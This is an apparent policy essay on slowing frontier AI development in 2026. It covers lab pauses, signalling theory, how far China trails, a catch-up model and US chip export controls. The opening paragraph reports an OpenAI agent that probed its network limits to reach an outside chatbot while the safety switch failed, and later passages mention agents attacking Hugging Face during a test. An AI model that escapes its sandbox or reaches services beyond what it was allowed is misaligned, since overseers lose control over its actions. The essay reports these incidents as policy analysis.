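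The September pause went further, suspending all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and any use of them with tools. It followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent given a search task that it was supposed to do offline tested the restrictions on its network access until it reached an outside chatbot, then sent it 18 requests for help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic safety switch failed to go off and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no connection to the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier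 model training*.

OpenAI paused for its own safety and did not ask any rival to do anything in return. It would restart once it had closed the gap in its controls and tested its defences again by attacking them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, uses "pacing" to mean pausing internal training or holding models back until they meet the company's own standards. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the industry should start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, describes the September pause as made "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards.

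On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training, the long initial stage of building a model, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. It said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in the meantime the company would move technical staff to safety and security and build systems to protect its models from theft. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help develop its successors.

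In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls such measures a demonstration of Anthropic's belief in the legislation the essay proposes. The laws would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI that builds AI. The demonstration's audience was therefore mainly American lawmakers and competitors. Amodei still regards stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

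### What the acts could tell a rival

Whatever the companies intended, foreign governments could watch them for evidence of how Americans would behave in a race. Promises are weak evidence, because a developer that meant to race would also promise to be careful. A costly signal is believable because it is an act that would cost too much for someone who did not mean it. Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, by when the cost is incurred and whether it depends on what the signaller does later.

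| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Effect of later conduct | Nearest act in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only breaking the promise costs anything | Public commitments to pace |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay |
| Instalment costs | Later, often as a stream | None | Embedded evaluators, extra monitoring |
| Reducible costs | At once | Keeping the promise recovers some of the cost | None |

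Patell and Guest apply these signals to promises not to use AI to "trample" other countries by threatening their survival. A developer that paces itself instead promises to build more slowly than it could. Patell and Guest's categories also apply to that promise, but not all of their conclusions do.

They also identify two reasons why AI makes any such promise harder to believe. The power shift problem is that a signal sent today has to hold in a future where AI has made the sender far stronger, and losses that look serious now may be trivial by then. The type shift problem is that the sender's intentions may change, because new people take over or because the prospect of dominance changes the people already in charge.

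OpenAI gave an example of type shift in August, when it paused as its Preparedness Framework required and announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. The company had good reasons for the rewrite, since most of the document dated from 2023, when the risks were theoretical. But a rival would see that OpenAI could replace the rule that bound it.

A public commitment constrains a developer only if somebody will punish it for breaking the commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from foreign opinion. Companies also answer to their staff, who can resign. OpenAI had already lost several senior safety people by August, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios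 that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. A foreign government can read about resignations and believe that they hurt the company, but it has less reason to think that the same people would resign if their company sped up to stay ahead of China.

Patell and Guest think sunk costs work badly as a promise not to trample others. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from being trusted, since trust gives it time to acquire the power it means to use, so it will readily accept the same sunk costs. A pause is a better signal about pacing because the developer gives up some of its lead, which a developer bent on winning values most. Even so, such a developer would fake this signal by pausing if it expected its rival to slow down by more than the pause set it back.

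A developer can use a short pause to feign restraint without losing much of its lead. If the lead is six to twelve months, OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October used up 3 to 6 per cent of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay 12 to 23 per cent. These figures are upper limits because much of the companies' other work continued. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, which makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, although other news may have moved the price. OpenAI paused because its controls had failed, so a rival can learn little from the pause about whether OpenAI would slow down when its controls were working.

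Embedded evaluators impose instalment costs on a developer, in staff time and in the risk that secrets leak. Taken alone, these costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, because a deceiver would accept them too. Evaluators are more useful for the information they produce. If they can see and report a broken promise, they make a public commitment harder to break quietly, which is why Amodei treats them as the step that makes the rest of the plan verifiable. METR has some credibility in this role. It raised the count of agents in the Hugging Face attack to about 700, and it reported that Anthropic was speeding up while the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

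A Chinese official would still have to trust an American nonprofit that works inside American companies on terms the companies set. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also by thezvi, reports that by December neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the promised full employee-like access, largely because both had intellectual property to protect. Some of that secrecy helps with pacing, since a leak would shorten the lead that a pause uses up. A company that discloses more in order to be believed might therefore also reveal more to a rival.

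Nobody tried reducible costs. Patell and Guest borrow the idea from work on threats, which uses the example of a state that builds bomb shelters. The shelters make the state's threat credible because it pays for them at once and recovers part of the cost if it does go to war. For restraint, they suggest escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. A laboratory could in principle post a bond that it would forfeit if evaluators caught it exceeding an agreed pace. The bond would have to be enormous, given how much a company might expect to earn from reaching superintelligence first.

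Patell and Guest also describe a foreclosure guarantee, which is stronger than any disincentive because it makes the forbidden act impossible. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the ability to design decisive weapons, or that refuse to help anyone design them. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that follows the rule might help build a successor that does not. Outsiders would also need to know that no secret system existed elsewhere. The INF Treaty came close to such a guarantee by requiring both countries to destroy the missiles it banned, though they could have built new ones. None of the 2026 measures resembles this, because the developers can reverse them. OpenAI can reconnect its training to the internet, and has said that it will when better safeguards justify it, and Anthropic can drop the 14-day wait at any time.

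A foreign rival could see the promises but had little reason to believe them, and it could see the pauses only through the companies' own announcements. It could directly observe new products, which did not stop appearing. Anthropic kept updating its most capable models during the autumn. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day before OpenAI's September pause ended, the company had just presented a range of more independent AI agents. Evaluators' published findings were probably the best evidence available to Beijing, and one of the main findings was that development had sped up.

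Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore give less weight to a laboratory's six-week delay than to what the president says.

### How others replied

Within days of the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all expressed support. Altman promised independent evaluators too. Musk said "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

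President Trump refused and called fear of AI a "hoax". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the president believes that, then in the earlier models' terms the prize for winning is close to its maximum, and only a very large catastrophe would make mutual restraint attractive to him. A foreign government could learn more about US intentions from his words than from any laboratory's pause, and his words suggested that the United States would not hold back.

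On 29 September Trump brought companies together to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI signed. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the measures in the accord: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. No court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". The accord includes a version of Amodei's first step but no limit on speed. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

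American competition law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back output or development risk being treated as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and the New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, also calls for collective action among laboratories together with government intervention. Companies that say they cannot slow down alone may therefore be unable to do so together legally unless the government, which does not want them to slow down, permits it. They can still legally pause on their own, but such pauses are short.

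The Chinese side called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The charge is self-interested, but the essay gives it some support, because Amodei asks for tighter restrictions on China immediately and offers mutual limits later, if verification proves possible. The Soviets saw a similar defect in Johnson's 1964 freeze proposal, which would have preserved the American advantage. The November essay again combines safety talks with continued export controls in the same step. A Chinese government that truly feared uncontrolled AI might still accept mutual limits, but it would have no reason to welcome the chip controls.

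Critics in the United States suspected a commercial motive behind the call to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for market share makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. The New Indian Express adds the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

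A slowdown that froze the order of the companies would suit the one in front, but that is true of any leader's proposal for restraint, even a sincere one. It is also harder to explain why Altman and Musk would back a plan designed to keep Anthropic ahead of them. Their endorsements required little of them, though, so they are not strong evidence either way. Anthropic's support for rules that outsiders enforce against it would be better evidence. In his November essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for laws that would block training when safety lags behind capability. If Congress passed these measures, it would matter much less whether Anthropic was trying to protect its lead.

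The companies have a stronger commercial interest in what they say about China. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese developers whose progress they describe, and controls on chips and distillation would hurt those competitors whether or not anyone used the extra time for safety. Amodei's estimate that the lead is short helps Anthropic by supporting the case for tighter controls and making a six-week delay look like a substantial sacrifice.

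## How much time a lead buys

A seven-month lead can allow a pause longer than seven months if the follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader, because the follower will slow down when the leader stops. Amodei's constraint, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, would be right if the follower gained nothing from the leader's work. Researchers disagree more about how much of the follower's progress comes from copying than about the length of the lead.

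### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have matched them an average of seven months later. The gaps ranged from four to fourteen months.

Those figures cover models up to December 2025. In July 2026 The Washington Post reported that British government researchers put a new Chinese model four to seven months behind American models at hacking, down from six to ten months the year before. In October the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the overall gap at three to six months. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicted it would widen to as much as nine months because the United States was tightening its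 restrictions on chips and copying.

Epoch AI dates models from their public release, which probably understates the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months for this, which makes the lead about nine months. Epoch AI also publishes a four-month lag for 2026, but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, regardless of country.

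All these numbers measure the lead, but a developer that wants to pause needs to know how long its rival would take to catch up. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this catch-up time is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchases of training material. An American slowdown would mainly reduce what China gets from copying.

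### How much of the progress is borrowed

The best-known estimate of how much distillation narrows the gap comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk reports it, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that should put China about 13 months behind. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves roughly the observed gap.

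80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That follows if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A 16-fold advantage, worth 13 months, is four doublings of 3.25 months each, so the 6.5 months attributed to distillation equal two doublings, or four times the chips.

People quote several other compute ratios, and they measure different things:

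| US compute compared with Chinese | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country manufactures |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top laboratories, including what they rent abroad |
| About 9 to 1 | All AI compute in each country, including what serves customers |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading US laboratory and one Chinese counterpart |

The 50 comes from 80,000 Hours. The 9 and the 3.5 come from Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. National compute shows how much AI a country could run across its economy and armed forces, but the speed of research depends on the compute that one team can use, because competing laboratories do not share their chips or results.

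IFP's conclusion depends heavily on which ratio is right. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months, a 3.5-to-1 advantage is worth about six months, which is close to the lead that Epoch observes. That ratio therefore leaves no shortfall in the lead for distillation to explain. The conversion from advantage to months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, whereas IFP's rate would make it about eleven months.

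Some experts think the importance of distillation is oversold. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a stronger model's output gives a laboratory a good start in training a reasoning model, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's account of how three Chinese companies had used Claude and judged the impact very mixed. But Saif Khan, a Washington policy researcher, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. Khan has also worked with IFP, so his estimate may not be independent of IFP's.

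Experiments show that distillation works, but not how much it helps the strongest models. The Hindustan Times describes one in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. A model that is already nearly as strong as the one it learns from has less to gain.

ChinaTalk suspects that IFP's figure of 6.5 months is too low, because a laboratory that is behind can benefit in ways other than distillation. If it waits a few months, it can buy the same training environments more cheaply, and it already knows which ideas worked. An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Laboratories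 cannot stop that kind of copying by policing their customers.

### When the leader stops

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the difference between a lead and a catch-up time into a formula. In its simplest version the follower's speed has two parts. Its own research advances at a steady rate *a*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the capability gap *G* each month, so the follower moves at *a* + δ*G*. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed:

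d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

As the gap closes there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) exp(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time *T*:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*

Here *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

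Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace. We measure the gap in months of progress at that pace, so *G*₀ is 6 and the follower's total speed is 1. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 0.8 of that speed and the follower's own research about 0.2, so δ is about 0.13. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4.9, which is 1.59, by δ gives about twelve months.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Follower's speed |
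|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan takes both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the twelve months is not a finding. Gan then calculates that the follower must be copying about 80 per cent of its progress for both figures to be true. With the same six-month lead, the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.3 months if the follower copies half of its progress, and 6.9 months if it copies a quarter.

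The compute estimates suggest that 80 per cent is too high. In a fuller version of Gan's model, where compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. Because research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, that speed corresponds to a leader with nearly 60 times the follower's compute. None of the estimates for laboratories is close to that ratio. At IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the follower's own research would run at 25 per cent of the leader's speed, and Gan's catch-up time for a follower at 27 per cent is 9.1 months. At 3.5 to 1, the follower's own research would run at 53 per cent, and the catch-up time would fall between 6.0 and 7.6 months.

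A six-month lead probably gives the leader seven to nine months, not twelve, unless Chinese laboratories get much less research out of each chip than American ones do. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to cover the same ground, even if it copied nothing, because compute has grown since the leader covered it.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves fast enough. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, it adds *v* to the gap *G* each month, while the follower closes *a* through its own research and δ*G* by copying. The gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/δ. When *v* is at least *a*, the follower never overtakes, because once it draws level it has nothing left to copy.

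Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, seems to have reached the same conclusion. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes Zhang banning the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased the reasoning, which was that distillation would at best keep closing the gap with Claude and would make Claude hard to surpass. The Information, an American outlet, reported another motive, to avoid angering the White House.

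In the worked example, *a* is 0.2, so the leader could run at a fifth of its old speed indefinitely without losing first place, but it would lose most of its time to react. Even at half speed, the gap would shrink from 6.0 to 2.2. If the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in under seven months instead of twelve.

The fuller version expresses the same threshold as a share of compute. A leader that normally uses half its compute to make models more capable could cut that share to 0.86 per cent and stay ahead. If it used only 0.5 per cent, with a quarter of its compute going to safety, it would fall behind after about 20 months. The 0.86 per cent figure assumes Gan's very weak follower. If the follower's own research matched IFP's ratio of 16 to 1, the threshold would be about 3 per cent, and at 3.5 to 1 it would be 14 per cent.

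### What limiting the rival adds

Limiting the follower lengthens the time it needs to catch up. By the formula, a small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds that percentage of the lead to the catch-up time. A small percentage cut in diffusion adds that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

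Cutting the follower's own research and cutting diffusion are equally useful only because the catch-up time in Gan's example is exactly twice the lead. If the follower copies half of its progress, a 10 per cent cut in its own research still adds 0.6 months, but the same cut in diffusion adds about 0.2. People who think the effect of distillation is exaggerated should therefore focus on restricting chips.

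For larger cuts, Gan used the fuller version, which also estimates the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. In each case the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing the lead and spends the time on safety research.

| Limit on the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Longest pause (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12.0 | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 13.4 | 24% |
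| Own research 25 per cent slower | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 15.2 | 18% |

These gains are modest for such drastic measures, and Gan does not model the measures' cost or feasibility. Halving what a follower learns from the leader would take far more than blocking distillers.

But in each case, the limit starts on the day the leader stops. An earlier limit gives the leader more time because the lead grows while the leader is still running at full speed. In the simple version, halving diffusion would lengthen a six-month lead to about nine months after one year and eventually to twelve. This favors limiting the rival before slowing down, unless the extra year of full-speed development is itself the danger.

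### Safety rules that can backfire

Gan warns about the leader's own rules. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineers' work to outperforming human scientists in every field. Having a powerful model and moving to a stronger one are both dangerous, and safety research reduces both risks. If the two countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent.

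A leader that adopts a monthly risk ceiling slows down just enough to keep its estimated risk below a fixed level. Taken alone, that would reduce the risk its own models pose from 75 to 65 per cent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader late, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up just as both are near their most powerful. A rule that research must use a model some months old, a long version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, has the same problem and raises the global risk to 87 per cent.

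| Leader's rule while the follower races | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on research, 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Research must use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The rules that work delay early or spread the delay out, but they work far less well under the assumptions of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, whoever finishes first somehow also removes the danger the other poses, perhaps with defences that only a superior AI could build. In the right-hand column, the follower still finishes, with its own weaker safety work, and a twelve-month pause by the leader barely helps. The RAND study and Roussel and colleagues disagree on the same point, whether one side's caution makes anybody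 else safer.

Even on the right, the risk after the pause falls from 94 to 47 per cent if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. A leader that wants to limit diffusion therefore has a strong reason to make an exception for safety research.

Gan calls these figures a scenario, and none of the percentages is a measurement. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from the same AI Futures Project example as the catch-up time. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the leader's best pause leaves a risk of 49 per cent instead of 29. The point about timing seems likely to hold with different numbers, because it assumes only that the rival keeps advancing when the leader slows down and that the danger grows with capability.

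### Spending compute instead of months

Parrack argues that the US should rely on its lead of several years in compute rather than its lead of a few months in research. Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because a laboratory cannot usefully run every experiment at once. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times the compute gives one leading US laboratory about 1.9 times the research speed of its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally capable. This closely matches Gan's assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute.

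The American laboratory could then match its rival's research speed with 29 per cent of its compute. Or it could use 57 per cent, twice as much as the rival, to move about 1.4 times as fast, and give the rest to safety and security. Parrack thinks this would widen its lead.

Copying complicates this. In Gan's terms, a leader must at least match the rival's own research speed to avoid being overtaken, and if it only matches that speed, its lead shrinks towards nothing. Whether 1.4 times is enough to widen the lead depends on how much the follower gains by copying, which IFP and its critics dispute.

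Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow companies much, since accidents already slow them down. Forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Slower research also need not mean less use of AI. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used only the same amount for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

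One of the three objections the essay takes up is that China might pool its companies' compute while American companies cannot, which is plausible given American competition law. If an American laboratory had 3.5 times as much compute as each of four Chinese ones, the four together would still have more. But the Hindustan Times reports that America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined, though the American companies need many of those chips for their customers.

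Another objection is that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. The argument would then fail too, because it depends entirely on the compute gap. An earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, so for the next few years leaks in the controls look like a bigger threat than Chinese chip production.

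The remaining objection is that the United States might misjudge its margin and fall behind by accident. In Gan's scenario, if the leader waits a full 36 months while the follower races, the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. But that result depends on the very weak follower in Gan's baseline, and a rival with 29 per cent of the leader's compute would be much harder to catch.

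ChinaTalk considers a similar scenario, in which the government restricts how much compute companies may use, or how far they may use AI to automate AI research. It expects this to remove a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the previous step took. At IFP's rate, a company that gave up half its compute would lose a little over three months, and one that gave up three quarters would lose 6.5. A lead of seven to nine months would survive the first loss. The second would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed for lack of new American models to copy.

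ChinaTalk also examines a rule that would make companies hold back finished models for longer. If copying American models gains China six months, releasing them six months later would roughly cancel that gain. Such a rule protects the lead better than a compute limit, but it does nothing about dangers inside the laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a test.

### How large a lead would be enough

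Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that any lead will satisfy Washington. On a recent visit, several people told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation so that it can feel comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, but the policies suggest that a larger lead is always better.

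Qian's explanation is psychological. Benchmarks have always shown China behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to think it is about to win, such as its talent, electricity or data. Qian finds most of these reasons weak. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, text. If officials count every Chinese strength as part of the race, no benchmark result will reassure them, and they can always argue that they must get ahead before slowing down.

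Some people have named figures for the lead, such as Anthropic's 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, the United States would have a year to spare if China copied nothing and its own research went no faster than America's had. But a figure alone is not a threshold, because naming one does not commit anybody to slow down when the lead reaches that size.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to become severely dangerous. If development reaches that point, companies would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research. They also want to extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, but they don't say how long it should be.

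To answer Qian, a threshold would need to set both a level of danger at which to slow down and a margin at which slowing down is acceptable. The margin should be a catch-up time, because how long a lead lasts depends on how much of its progress the follower copies. If the safety work needs twelve months, Gan's simple formula puts the necessary lead at six months when the follower copies 80 per cent of its progress, nearly nine when it copies half, and more than ten when it copies a quarter. On ChinaTalk's figure of a nine-month lead, and with a follower that copies half, the United States already has a little over twelve months. The government would also have to decide whether unreleased models count towards the lead, who measures it, and how short the remaining catch-up time may become before development speeds up again.

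## US measures to slow Chinese developers: chips and copying

A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and the United States tries to slow Chinese developers in both. Export controls on chips limit their research, while safeguards against distillation limit copying. Delayed releases and tighter security could limit copying further, and none of these measures requires Beijing's consent.

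### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. BIS later said they were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make them. The ban on buying chips limits the compute Chinese developers have now, while the ban on chipmaking tools limits what they will have in several years, when they might otherwise have replaced American chips with their own.

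BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since then, mostly to close gaps. In October 2023 it changed the performance thresholds that decide which chips need a licence. It also based the licence requirement on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where the chips were going, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory AI chips depend on. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, those rules were meant to delay both China's advanced AI and its domestic chip industry. In Maurer's terms, these are limits for advantage because they slow only the rival.

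The Biden administration's last measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, went much further. It would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to chips, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it tightened the limits on manufacturing. Some foreign chipmakers with factories in China had been able to import American equipment without a licence. BIS ended this exemption in August 2025, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). It would license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but nothing that expanded or upgraded them.

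The administration then loosened the limits on Chinese chip purchases. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. An independent American tester must check the chips, and the seller must show that American customers will not go short. The computing power sold may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. But 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying, to protect China's own chip industry.

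Chinese companies preferred to rent computing power. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Its rule of 19 November 2026 abandons that position. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies headquartered in China more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is small for a training cluster. The rule treats linked data centres as one and covers chips already installed. Operators that served such customers before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the user is an American company.

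| Date | What BIS did | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Compute now, and chip production later |
| October 2023 | Changed thresholds and tied licences to a company's headquarters | Purchases by Chinese companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory | Chinese-made AI chips |
| August 2025 | Ended licence-free tools for foreign-owned factories in China | Growth of chip production in China |
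| January 2026 | Opened H200 sales to case-by-case approval | Compute now (a loosening) |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access through foreign data centres | Rented compute |

The legal basis for the November rule may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it lacked that power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

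### Whether the controls slow anyone down

The most specific evidence concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. It rents its compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. An unnamed person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to stretch to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas compute, because capacity inside China could not replace it. The next flagship would then arrive around mid-2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries the story, adds that Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe.

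This is one source's worst-case forecast. The November rule was about a week old at the time, so it cannot have caused the earlier delays. But there are some early signs that the rule works. Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports of spare capacity in Asian data centres that used to serve Chinese customers.

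The loss would be smaller for China as a whole. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, losing a quarter would set China back by about 1.3 months and losing a third by about 1.9. These figures wrongly assume that remote compute is spread evenly among developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend on overseas centres more than other Chinese developers, which combine Nvidia and domestic hardware.

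Smuggling is the oldest weakness of the controls. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimated that a billion dollars' worth of banned chips entered China in the few months after April 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) mentions federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting servers worth 2.5 billion dollars. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China.

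Enforcement is often slow. In February 2026 the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay 252 million dollars, the legal maximum, for equipment it had shipped illegally in 2021 and 2022. But pressure on the right country can work quickly. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

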